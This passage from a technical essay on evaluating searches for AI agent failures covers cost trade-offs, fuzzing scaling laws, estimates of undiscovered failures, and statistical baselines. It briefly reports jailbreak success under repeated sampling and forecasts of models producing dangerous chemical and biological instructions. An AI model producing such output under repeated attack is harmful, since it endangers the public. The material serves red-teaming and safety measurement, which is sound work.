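Pirazzini and Lange (2026), in *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*, used ShinkaEvolve, which Lange helped to develop, to look for faster ways to fit equations to data. On one task, ShinkaEvolve's best program after 200 proposals was 1.16 times as fast as the best of 200 independent samples. Again, the two methods made the same number of proposals but did not necessarily use the same number of tokens. If each proposal cost six times as much as an independent sample here too, the same money would have bought about 1,200 samples. It is unclear whether the extra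 1,000 would have closed the gap, since extra samples helped so little in the study by Oved and colleagues.

### When running the agent is the main cost

These studies measure the score of the single best program, which may stop improving after a few thousand samples. But if 5% of random trials fail in a failure search, running six times as many will produce six times as many failures on average, though many may be of the same kind. Extra random trials can therefore help more in failure search than in program search.

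On the other hand, checking a program is often cheap, while running an agent can require many calls to a language model. Let r be the cost of proposing a random test, g the cost of proposing a guided one, and t the cost of running the agent. If a guided trial is m times as likely to fail, guidance finds more failures for the same money when

m > (g + t) / (r + t).

Suppose that a random proposal uses 1 unit of the budget and a guided one uses 6, and that 5% of random trials and 15% of guided trials fail. The table shows the average number of failures each method finds with a budget of 5,600 units.

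| Cost of running the agent | Random trials | Guided trials | Failures, random | Failures, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,600 | 933 | 280 | 140 |
| 1.5 | 2,240 | 747 | 112 | 112 |
| 10 | 509 | 350 | 25 | 53 |
| 50 | 110 | 100 | 5.5 | 15 |

If running the agent costs almost nothing, random sampling finds twice as many failures for the same money, because a guided proposal costs six times as much and guided search finds only three times as many failures per trial. If a run costs 50 units, the extra 5 units for guidance add only about 10% to the cost of a trial, and guided search finds 2.7 times as many failures for the same money.

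Thompson sampling on a fixed list is a form of guidance that adds almost no cost, because it only needs to draw a few random numbers per choice. When it doubled the number of failures found in the τ-bench study, it therefore also roughly halved the cost per failure.

Gideoni and colleagues tested agent designs in a setting similar to the last row of the table. Each search method generated scaffolds, programs that organize several calls to a language model, to answer questions from a mathematics competition. Evaluating a scaffold typically costs between $1 and $10, far more than writing one, so the researchers compared the methods by number of evaluations, using about 60 for ShinkaEvolve and 50 for independent sampling.

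Guidance had very little overhead here but brought no clear advantage. When Gideoni and colleagues evaluated each chosen scaffold ten times, the one from ShinkaEvolve had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling in a single evaluation. Both searches had chosen their scaffolds partly because of lucky scores, and a simple majority vote among several answers did better than either scaffold on new questions. Noisy scores can leave little gain from guidance, even when its overhead is low.

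### Costs outside the trial

Repeated runs can use more of the budget than proposals do. If a guided search runs each configuration three times to get a reliable score, and each run uses 50 units, a configuration uses 156 units including the proposal. A random configuration run once uses 51, also including the proposal. Even if guided configurations are three times as likely to be worth reporting, guided search then finds no more of them than random sampling on the same budget.

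Repeating only the promising configurations saves money. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that evaluating every scaffold briefly, then re-evaluating only the best 20% more thoroughly, costs about half as much as evaluating all of them thoroughly.

Judge calls also add to the cost. A database check may be enough to count failures, but a guided search may also need a language model to grade each conversation. If grading adds 10 units, a guided trial in the last row of the table takes 66 units instead of 56, and the gain falls from 2.7 times to 2.3 times. If the judge is also the oracle, as in the STELLAR experiments, both methods need the judge calls.

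Gideoni and colleagues tuned some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because it was not competitive with the baselines at its defaults. They counted dozens of settings in such tools beyond those that all the methods share, and none in independent sampling. Beck and colleagues tuned the randomness of the model's output separately for each method and task, with three runs each, but lacked the resources to tune every other setting this way.

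Suppose a tester tries ten settings on another agent, with 100 trials for each, before running a 1,000-trial guided search. At the failure rates above, the search finds 150 failures. Random sampling could use all 2,000 trials on the agent of interest and find 100, so the gain falls from threefold to 1.5-fold, even if generating proposals takes no extra resources. The gain rises back toward threefold if the tester can reuse the chosen settings for many later searches.

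Guided search and random sampling both use tokens on proposals that fail. When Oved and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the Heilbronn problem, only 1,612 of 8,000 independent samples produced a valid program. Each attempt used about 3,100 tokens, so each valid program took about 15,300. Generating agent tests automatically can also be wasteful, since ProbeAgent rejected about two-thirds of its attempts to build one. Leaving failed attempts out of the count makes the method that produces more of them look more efficient than it is.

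### Waiting for earlier results

Guided search also takes longer because it has to wait for each batch of results. On the mathematical problems, Gideoni and colleagues' two baselines took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten hours with the same $20 budget.

Suppose a tester has a budget of 1,000 trials, each trial takes five minutes, and 100 can run at once. Random sampling finishes in 50 minutes and finds 50 failures if 5% of trials fail. A guided search that chooses 20 tests at a time leaves 80 slots idle and takes 250 minutes. It finds 150 failures if 15% of its trials fail, but only 30 in the first 50 minutes. Random sampling is therefore better for a tester who has an hour, and guided search is better for one who has an afternoon. Idle slots cost nothing if the tester pays by the token, but they cost as much as busy ones if the tester rents the machines by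 the hour.

Larger batches reduce waiting time. The guided search would also finish in 50 minutes if it ran 100 tests at a time, though it would use its results to choose new tests only nine times instead of 49. Even if this lowered the share of tests that found failures from 15% to 10%, the search would find 100 failures, twice as many as random sampling.

How much a search loses from larger batches depends on the problem. Beck and colleagues compared batches of 64 and 512 programs, keeping the total number of programs the same. With the larger batches, the search updated its best program an eighth as often, but it was still among the best methods on one problem. On circle packing, a search with batches of 512 reached its record score in 14 rounds and under five hours.

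The tester can instead run several small guided searches side by side, but each then has less time to build on what it finds. Pirazzini and Lange compared one search of 200 proposals with two independent searches of 100. On one of their two tasks, the single search produced a program 1.23 times as fast as the better result from the two shorter searches. That result was also slower than the best of 200 independent samples. On the other task, dividing the search made little difference.

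## How failure discovery grows with the search budget

A comparison at one budget, even one counted in tokens or dollars, does not show how the methods would compare at ten times that budget. The number of distinct kinds of failure found rarely grows in proportion to the budget. The most detailed measurements of this growth come from fuzzing, where a tester can run thousands of inputs per second.

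### The exponential cost of new bugs

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, collected more than four CPU-years (one processor running for a year) of results from almost 300 open-source programs. They ran LibFuzzer, a fuzzer developed at Google, for six hours at a time on 263 programs from Google's public fuzzing service and 25 from a standard test suite with known vulnerabilities. They ran AFL, another fuzzer, on six more programs for four days at a time, and for 90 days on one of them, the XML library libxml2. They counted vulnerabilities and runs that crashed, and measured several kinds of code coverage.

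The study estimated the effect of extra machines without running them, by dividing its recorded times by the number of machines. A crash after 64 minutes on one machine therefore counted as a crash after one minute on 64 machines. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead, which makes the results optimistic.

Finding the same bugs twice as fast takes twice as many machines. On the 263 programs, one machine took 5 hours and 55 minutes to make 166 runs crash, and 512 machines would take about 42 seconds. The second figure is the one-machine time divided by 512, so it is guaranteed to fit this pattern.

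Finding additional bugs in the same time takes many more machines. Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of finds. A linear fit to the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation in vulnerabilities found in the test suite and more than 98% of the variation in crashing runs on the 263 programs. In a hypothetical example from Böhme and Falk, if raising the number of machines from 25,000 to 2.5 million uncovers five new bugs in a month, an attacker would need about 250 million machines to find another five.

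AFL's results were less regular. On three of the six programs, the number of inputs that AFL kept because they reached something new followed a straight line, and on the other three it grew even more slowly. On Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, eight machines would cover as much code in 45 minutes as 64 machines. On libxml2, however, discovery sped up after a slow stretch. The 90-day runs fitted two straight lines with different slopes, so extending the first line would have underestimated later discoveries.

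Both fuzzers used coverage to guide their search, so guidance did not remove the pattern, but it can make the line steeper. In a preliminary experiment with up to 32 machines, guided fuzzers that shared every useful input covered far more new branches per doubling than unguided fuzzers. Guided fuzzers that worked separately scaled little better than unguided ones. A tester who runs several guided searches in parallel may lose much of the benefit of guidance unless the searches share useful inputs.

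Böhme and Falk left out programs that crashed or stopped yielding new code within the first few minutes. They also removed the starting files that came with the 263 programs, because discovery had often almost stopped already when those files were used. Their lines therefore describe searches in which there is still plenty to find.

### A model with six kinds of failure

A small model of random sampling produces the same pattern. Suppose the booking agent has six kinds of failure. The most common appears in one random trial in 10, the next in one in 100, and so on down to one in a million. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the average number of kinds found in n trials is

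S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n].

With 1,000 trials, the tester is almost certain to find the two most common kinds. The chance of finding the third is 63%, and for the other three it is about 10%, 1% and 0.1%, so the tester finds 2.7 kinds on average. With 10,000 trials, the third kind becomes almost certain, the fourth has a 63% chance, and the average rises to 3.7. Each tenfold increase in the budget adds about one kind to the average.

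The pattern depends on how the probabilities are spread. The table compares the six-kind model with three alternatives. In the first, all six kinds each have a probability of one in 1,000. In the second, one kind has a probability of one in 10 and the other five each have a probability of one in a million. The third has one kind at one in 10, two at one in 100, four at one in 1,000, and so on up to 32 at one in a million.

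| Trials | One kind at each level | All at 1 in 1,000 | One common, five very rare | Twice as many at each rarer level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 13.9 |
| 100,000 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 28.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 51.2 |

If all kinds of failure are equally likely, the tester finds most of them over a short range of budgets and then nothing more. With one common kind and five very rare ones, the curve is flat from 100 to 10,000 trials, so a tester might wrongly conclude that the agent has only one kind of failure. In the last column, each tenfold increase in the budget roughly doubles the number of kinds found.

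In similar simulations by Böhme and Falk, random sampling produced a nearly straight line when the probabilities of 1,000 kinds of bug were spread evenly over a wide logarithmic range. They note that the rule fails if there is only one kind of bug or if all kinds are equally likely. They infer from the straight lines in their data that the bugs in real programs range from very common to extremely rare. The probabilities of agent failures may be spread differently, and how a tester divides failures into kinds also affects the curve.

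### Estimating what remains undiscovered

A tester doesn't know these probabilities, but random trials contain a clue about what is still missing. If many kinds of failure have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared at all. The Good-Turing estimate turns this into a number:

chance that the next trial shows a new kind ≈ f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of trials. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised such estimates while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

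Suppose 500 random trials of the booking agent produce 60 failures of 11 kinds, and four of those kinds appear only once. The failure rate is 12%, but the estimated chance that the next trial shows a new kind is 4/500, or 0.8%. At 0.8% per trial, the tester would wait about 125 trials for the next new kind. Another 500 trials should reveal at most about four new kinds on average, because the chance of finding a new kind falls with each one found.

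The estimate works because each trial can stand in for the next one. If a trial's kind of failure appears in none of the other 499 trials, it would have been new to a tester who had seen only those. This is true of four of the 500 trials, so about 0.8% of new trials should also reveal a new kind of failure.

The estimate can be far off in a small sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error after N independent draws is no more than

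1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / N).

For 500 trials and 95% confidence, this error bound is 23 percentage points, which is too large to check an estimate of 0.8%. For 100,000 trials it is still 1.6 points. The bound covers the worst case, and typical errors are much smaller. In simulations in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), the estimate closely followed the true value on two artificial distributions with 100 possible outcomes each.

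The Good-Turing estimate is crude when there are only a few kinds of failure. In the six-kind model, after 1,000 trials, the true chance that the next trial finds a new kind averages about one in 2,100, and the estimate has nearly the same average. But in 57% of 1,000-trial samples, no kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero even though the rarest kinds are almost certainly still missing. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, avoid this by setting the number of kinds seen once to one when it is zero, which makes the estimate 1/n for n trials.

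Lee and Böhme study residual risk, the chance that the next input reveals a bug when a fuzzer has found none. There are no failures to count, so researchers count pieces of code. A new bug is one kind of new event, so the chance of seeing anything new is an upper bound on the chance of finding a bug. For an agent, a tester could count sequences of tool calls.

One input can reach many pieces of new code at once, which distorts the estimate. In Lee and Böhme's hypothetical program, the hundredth input is the first to enter a long branch. The number of code elements reached exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate rises to 10.21, which is too large to be a probability. Lee and Böhme therefore count the inputs that reached at least one of these elements. Three inputs did, so the estimate is 3%. Agent tests need the same correction if one trial can show several kinds of failure.

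The correction was tested using AFL++ with its coverage guidance switched off, in 20 runs of 24 hours on each of eight programs. The median error of the corrected estimate was about a fifth that of the Good-Turing estimate. On the database program SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell below one in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes on average. The corrected estimate fell below that threshold after 7.2 minutes, and the Good-Turing estimate took almost six hours.

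The corrected estimate is still a loose bound on the risk of bugs, because most new code contains none. On four programs where the fuzzer found bugs, the corrected estimate's average error was between 39 and 348 times the true risk, compared with between 124 and 3,557 times for the Good-Turing estimate.

### Why adaptive search breaks the estimate

Good-Turing estimation assumes that every trial is an independent draw from the same distribution. A guided search changes its distribution as it learns, so a failure that was almost impossible at the start may become likely later.

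In a talk for Never Work in Theory, Böhme calculates how many inputs different fuzzers need to crash the program that fails only on "bad!", when each character can take 256 values. Purely random inputs need about four billion on average. A fuzzer that changes one random character at a time needs only about 1,000 if it starts from "bad?". A coverage-guided fuzzer that starts from a random input needs about 10,000. Once it has built up "bad?", each new input is about a million times as likely to cause the crash as a purely random one, an increase that no count from its early trials could have predicted.

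A guided search can also make the estimate too low by testing similar cases repeatedly. Suppose a search runs 1,000 trials on variations of one cancellation request and records 300 failures, all of the same kind. The estimate is zero because no kind of failure appears exactly once, but none of the trials tested refunds or group bookings.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing greatly understate the risk in guided fuzzing. To bring the true risk below a chosen limit, an engineer might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer than those estimates suggest.

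Lee and Böhme compare the two main remedies that researchers have proposed. Both rely on the fact that a coverage-guided fuzzer changes its distribution only when it adds an input to the list it mutates. One remedy restarts the count after each addition, ignoring older trials. The other makes a separate estimate for each input on the list, then averages the estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer chooses each input. When Lee and Böhme added their own correction to the second remedy, its error fell on every program they tested.

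These remedies would be hard to apply to many searches for agent failures. An evolutionary search with a population of 20 may change its distribution after every 20 trials, which is too few for a useful count. A language model that reads a growing record of results may change its distribution after every trial. If the tester also runs independent random trials, the ordinary estimate is valid for those, but it describes only what random sampling would find next.

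### Power laws in repeated sampling

Researchers have measured a related curve by giving language models many attempts at the same tasks. They usually count correct answers, but the same statistics apply to failures. A tester would run every configuration k times and measure the share that failed at least once.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from several models. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. For most models and tasks, the share solved, c, roughly followed

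c ≈ exp(a · k^b),

where k is the number of attempts and a and b are negative constants. This means that −ln c follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by about the same factor. When c is close to 1, −ln c is almost equal to the share of problems still unsolved. Some curves fitted the formula poorly, especially on a set of formal proofs.

The power law is surprising because a single task does not follow one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of no success after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the spread of p across tasks. Easy tasks are solved early, so the remaining tasks are increasingly hard ones.

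Suppose every task has a 50% chance of success per attempt. After nine attempts, about 0.2% of tasks remain unsolved. Now suppose the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average is still 50%. The share of tasks that remain unsolved is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 1),

which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. Nearly all of the remaining tasks have very low chances of success.

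More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that −ln c follows a power law k^(−b), with b positive, if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. The even spread is the case b = 1. If b = 0.3, very hard tasks are more common, and ten times as many attempts only halve the unsolved share. If no task has a chance below some minimum, the curve eventually falls faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues use this to explain why Llama 3 8B was an exception in earlier experiments on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safety training. The model complied with every harmful request within the number of attempts allowed, so there were no very resistant requests to slow the curve's fall.

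Because the hardest tasks determine the later part of the curve, a few attempts per task can give a misleading forecast. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show how this happens when the unsolved share is the sum of two power laws. For example, suppose it is

0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1.

The share of tasks that remain unsolved falls from 100% after one attempt to 17% after ten. A power law through those two points predicts that only 0.08% will remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts, but the true figure is 4.0%, almost 50 times as high. The first term dominates at the start and the second later.

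Kazdan and colleagues instead use the number of successes on each task to fit a Beta distribution of p across tasks. They also give more attempts to the tasks with the fewest successes. Their forecasts were closer to the measured results than those of earlier methods, including straight-line fits that sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. They could not check success probabilities below about one in 10,000 because they had only 10,000 attempts per task. Their method requires independent attempts, so it does not cover jailbreaks that adapt to earlier replies.

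### Forecasting rare behaviours

A developer may want to know whether a behaviour that never appeared in 1,000 test queries will appear among 100,000 real ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures the probability that each query produces the behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. It then uses the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest one in a larger set of queries.

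Each query has some probability of producing a failure. Let Q(n) be the value that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that −ln Q(n) follows a power law in n. Suppose Q(100) is one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in n has multiplied the exponent by two-thirds, and under the power law each further tenfold increase does the same. The next exponents are −2.67 and −1.78, so the forecasts are about one in 460 for 10,000 queries and one in 60 for 100,000.

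They tested the method on queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

The main method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler forecast, which fitted a bell curve to transformed values from all the queries, was wrong by a factor of about 250 on average. The main method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of its other forecasts must have been much further off. It underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler forecast. Even with 1,000 test queries, its forecasts of the chance that the harmful sentence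 would appear at least once in a large deployment were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average.

Errors were much smaller for more common behaviour. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key term from the dangerous instructions. The average error was a factor of about 1.5. This experiment is closer to agent testing, where the tester often has to estimate a probability by running the agent repeatedly.

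*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts on another set of harmful requests, using 30% of 7,725 queries to forecast the risk in the rest. The queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, split at random, so paraphrases of the same request could fall on both sides. Forecasting the risk for unfamiliar requests would probably be harder.

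These forecasts depend on the test queries coming from the same distribution as later ones. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model's replies. They also warn that optimizing for a behaviour can turn up examples too rare to matter in practice, or miss the behaviour by searching in the wrong place.

### Crossing curves

The six-kind model also shows that which method looks best depends on the budget. The next table compares random sampling with three imaginary guided searches. The narrow search has a 10% chance per trial of finding each of the three most common kinds but never finds the others. Each trial of the tenfold search is ten times as likely to find each kind as a random trial. The slow starter spends its first 1,000 trials on tuning and records no failures during them. After that, each of its trials is 100 times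 as likely to find each kind as a random trial, with the probability capped at 100%.

| Trials | Random sampling | Narrow search | Tenfold search | Slow starter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| 100,000 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 |

The narrow search is the best choice for 100 trials, the tenfold search for 1,000 and the slow starter for 10,000. Random sampling beats the slow starter at 1,000 trials and the narrow search at 10,000. A researcher could truthfully report any one of these comparisons alone, and readers' impression of whether guidance works would depend on which one it was.

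The tenfold search and random sampling both find about one more kind of failure with each tenfold increase in budget, so the tenfold search stays about one kind ahead until it begins to run out of new kinds. Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern among models from the same family. On a logarithmic scale, the models' curves had similar slopes but started at different points.

A guided search's percentage lead over random sampling shrinks as the budget grows, even if its efficiency stays the same. The tenfold search finds 57% more kinds of failure than random sampling after 100 trials but only 26% more after 10,000, though it still needs only a tenth as many trials to find the same number of kinds. Böhme and Falk therefore recommend comparing fuzzers by how long they take to find the same bugs. A lead can also shrink because the failures run out, as happened when Thompson sampling had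 used most of the recorded τ-bench trials.

If each trial of the tenfold search costs ten times as much as a random one, the search loses its head start, and the two methods find about the same number of kinds of failure for the same money. A method with a better slope can overcome a higher cost per trial, but only if the budget is large enough.

Jones and colleagues encountered this trade-off when they compared two models for generating harmful queries. In one example, queries from Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher worst-case probability than the same number from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that probability rose faster as the number of queries grew. But each Sonnet query cost ten times as much, so the available budget allowed more Haiku queries, and these produced the better result.

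They also tested whether small samples could predict which model would do better for a given budget. Across 223 combinations of sample size, budget and cost, the forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Small samples can therefore reveal a large difference between methods, but they predict poorly where two similar curves will cross.

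## What baselines an agent-robustness paper should report

A researcher who reports only one budget, or only one run of each method, can make almost any search look good. Fuzzing researchers have measured how often this happens in their field. Agent researchers probably have even more reason to do it, because running an agent is much more expensive than running a fuzzer.

### Two audits of fuzzing papers

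Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 fuzzing papers from 2012 to 2018 and found problems in every evaluation. Seventeen papers did not report the number of runs per fuzzer, which Klees and colleagues took to mean one. Twelve of the other 15 gave no measure of how much the results varied. Only about a quarter of the 32 counted actual bugs. Most counted crashing inputs and used unreliable shortcuts to remove duplicates.

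To find out whether such flaws matter, Klees and colleagues compared AFL with AFLFast, a version that changes how AFL chooses inputs to mutate. On one program, a single AFL run found about 1,200 crashing inputs and a single AFLFast run about 800, but the medians over 30 runs were 448 for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast. With different starting files, AFLFast led 4 to 0 in crashing inputs after six hours, but AFL led 14 to 8 after 24 hours. Both differences were statistically significant. On another program, AFLFast found significantly more crashing inputs, but its lead in actual bugs was not significant (p = 0.066).

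Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) checked in *SoK* whether practice had improved. They collected 289 fuzzing papers from leading security and software engineering conferences between 2018 and 2023, and reviewed a random sample of 150.

| Flaw | Share of the 150 papers |
|---|---|
| No measure of effect size | 88% |
| No measure of uncertainty | 73% |
| No statistical test | 63% |
| Fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment | 55% |
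| Starting files not disclosed | 50% |
| No comparison with a relevant rival or with the tool's own starting point | 23% |
| Unequal computing resources | 5% |

In four of the eight papers in the last row, the new tool had extra time to analyse the program or prepare its starting files before the timed run began. An agent researcher would make the same mistake by leaving tuning out of the budget.

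Many of the reported bugs were also doubtful. Researchers often cite CVEs, public identifiers for security flaws, as evidence that a fuzzer works on real software. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVEs from 35 papers. Developers had fixed or acknowledged 43% of them and ignored 20%, while 11% were invalid and the remaining 26% were not yet public.

Schloegel and colleagues then examined eight of the papers more closely and could not fully confirm their claims. They had picked papers that caught their attention during the review, so this does not show how often fuzzing results fail to hold up. The FuzzJIT paper reported 16% to 33% more code coverage than a rival, Fuzzilli. Schloegel and colleagues measured 2% to 12% less, and suspect that the original comparison used an outdated version of Fuzzilli. On three programs, MemLock produced many more "unique" crashes than AFL but found three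 actual bugs, while AFL found four.

On one program, FishFuzz covered 8.44% more code than AFL++ when the researchers measured coverage on FishFuzz's own modified copy. That copy included extra code that only FishFuzz had tried to explore. On a standard copy, FishFuzz's lead was 1.69%. As in the MORLOT study, much of the advantage came from how the researchers measured success.

### Testing whether a difference is real

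*A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) reviewed 16 software engineering papers from 2009. In half of them, researchers had run the algorithm only once on at least some programs. Five used statistical analysis, and none gave a standardized effect size. A later journal article, *A Hitchhiker's guide to statistical tests for assessing randomized algorithms*, extended the review to 2010 and found the same tendency.

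One of the 16 was an award-winning paper on repairing bugs with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm started with 40 random candidates and could evaluate 400 in total. For half of the programs, it needed 41 evaluations or fewer on average, so it usually found the repair among the initial random candidates. The paper had no random baseline. Arcuri and Briand conclude that researchers should always compare a search algorithm with at least random search, to check that the problem isn't simply easy.

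They recommend the Mann-Whitney U-test, which ranks the runs of both methods together and checks whether one method's runs rank higher than chance would explain. Comparing means can give a different answer, because random sampling often finds a failure early but sometimes takes very long. Suppose each random trial has a 1% chance of finding a failure, so random sampling needs 100 trials on average, while another method always needs 85. The other method has the lower mean, but random sampling finds a failure first 57% of the time.

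A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter, so Arcuri and Briand also ask for an effect size. The Vargha-Delaney effect size (Â₁₂) is the probability that a run of method A gives a higher result than a run of method B, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means neither method tends to do better.

Suppose a guided search of the booking agent finds 4, 7, 8, 9 and 12 kinds of failure in five runs, and random sampling finds 3, 5, 6, 7 and 10. There are 25 ways to pair a guided run with a random one. The guided run wins 17 of them and ties one, so

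Â₁₂ = (17 + 0.5) / 25 = 0.70.

With many runs, it is easier to use the formula

Â₁₂ = (R₁/m − (m + 1)/2) / n,

where m and n are the numbers of runs of A and B, and R₁ is the sum of A's ranks when all the runs are in order from lowest to highest. Here R₁ is 32.5, which again gives 0.70.

The U-test gives a p-value of about 0.35 for these ten runs, so the lead could easily be due to chance. By a standard approximation, a tester would need about 33 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this large. The effect size, Â₁₂, also doesn't measure how large the lead is. It would be 1 if every guided run found 11 kinds and every random run found 10, so a paper should report the counts as well.

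Some runs never find a failure, which leaves no number of trials to rank. Arcuri and Briand suggest comparing the share of runs that succeeded, using Fisher's exact test and an odds ratio. If guided search succeeds in 9 of 10 runs and random sampling in 5 of 10, the odds ratio is

(9.5 / 1.5) / (5.5 / 5.5) ≈ 6.3,

where the extra 0.5 in each count prevents division by zero. This looks like a large advantage, but the p-value is 0.14.

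Arcuri and Briand recommend 1,000 runs of each method where that is practical, while Schloegel and colleagues ask for at least ten. Three runs of each method are too few for the U-test. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those splits put one group entirely above the other, so even a perfect separation has a p-value of 0.1. With ten runs of each method, the test reliably detects only large effects, of about 0.86 or more.

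The two guides disagree about papers that make several comparisons. If five comparisons are independent and none reflects a real difference, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 23%. Schloegel and colleagues recommend correcting for this. Arcuri and Briand do not recommend the usual Bonferroni correction, partly because it may tempt researchers to hide comparisons. They ask for every p-value instead, so that readers can apply a correction themselves.

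### Six baselines

**Random sampling** tests whether the whole method finds more failures than a search that ignores earlier results. Arcuri and Briand explicitly call for this baseline, and Schloegel and colleagues add that all methods should have the same resources, starting material and measure of success. For agents, this means that both searches should use the same possible configurations, constraints and oracle. Sorokin and colleagues, for example, use rules to prevent contradictory requests, such as a search for a car repair shop that serves Italian food. A random baseline without these rules would waste trials on requests that no driver would make.

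**An evenly spread sample** tests whether variety alone explains guided search's gain over random sampling. It could be a Latin hypercube or a combinatorial sample that includes every pair of values from any two settings. With six settings of ten values each, covering every pair takes at least 100 tests. This recommendation is an inference from experiments by Sorokin and colleagues, in which a combinatorial method did much better than random sampling on one system.

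If a language model writes the tests, the paper should also report results for **independent draws from the same model**, made with the same instructions, examples and tools but no record of earlier results. If these draws do as well as the full method, the model's prior knowledge is enough to explain the method's success. Researchers already use this baseline in program search. Its value for failure search is an inference from cases in which a model did well without feedback, such as when GPT-4o wrote aircraft configurations for Mehta and colleagues.

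**The full method with shuffled feedback** is the most direct test of guidance. Suppose an evolutionary search runs 20 configurations at a time. After each batch, the program records the real results for the final count, then randomly reassigns the 20 fitness scores among the configurations. The search selects and mutates as usual, but the scores no longer indicate which configurations came closest to failure.

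If the full method beats random sampling but not the version with shuffled scores, the gain comes from something other than feedback, such as better starting tests or mutations that produce harder requests. If it beats the shuffled version but not random sampling, feedback helps, but only enough to make up for some other weakness in the method. When a language model guides the search by reading whole transcripts, the tester has to withhold those too, because they still show what happened in each test.

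Schloegel and colleagues used a similar control on DARWIN, a fuzzer that evolves the probability of applying each kind of mutation. They replaced the evolved probabilities with random ones that changed at regular intervals, and found no significant difference in coverage. They recommend switching off separate parts of a method in this way. The idea of shuffling an agent search's scores is inferred from that advice and from the shuffling experiment by Gupta, Hartford and Liu.

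**A simple greedy rule**, such as usually returning to whatever has failed most, tests whether a more complicated way of using feedback is any better. This recommendation is also an inference, mainly from the τ-bench study, where a greedy rule achieved most of the gain.

*Where World Models Break* (2026) compares its new search method, BasinLens, with random search and a simpler guided method, ordinary Bayesian optimization. Each searches a library of 12,016 inputs for ones that cause large errors in a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will change. Within 64 queries, random search reached a chosen threshold in 10.9% of runs, Bayesian optimization in 40.6%, and BasinLens in 54.7%. BasinLens was clearly better than random search (p = 0.000004). Its lead over Bayesian optimization was significant on two other measures but not on this one (p = 0.061). Without the Bayesian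 baseline, readers might have credited BasinLens with the whole improvement over random search.

Finally, **the true set of failures** shows what each method missed. A tester can find it only by trying every configuration, as in the valet-parking study. If 10.9% of runs with 64 random draws succeed, about 22 of the 12,016 library inputs probably reach the threshold, but evaluating them all would give the exact number. For an agent, the tester needs a failure rate for each configuration rather than a yes or no. With ten types of request and five tool conditions, running each combination 20 times would take 1,000 trials and estimate each rate with a standard error of at most about 11 percentage points. This recommendation is an inference from the parking study and TESTNAV.

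### Figures to report with the baselines

Even with good baselines, the results depend on which failures count as discoveries. *DreamTest* (2026), which studies agents trained by reinforcement learning, identifies two ways earlier evaluations could go wrong. Some relied on failures recorded during training, although the final agent might no longer fail in the same configurations. Some also started the search from known failures and could count them again as discoveries. *DreamTest* therefore reruns each configuration on the final agent and counts only new failures.

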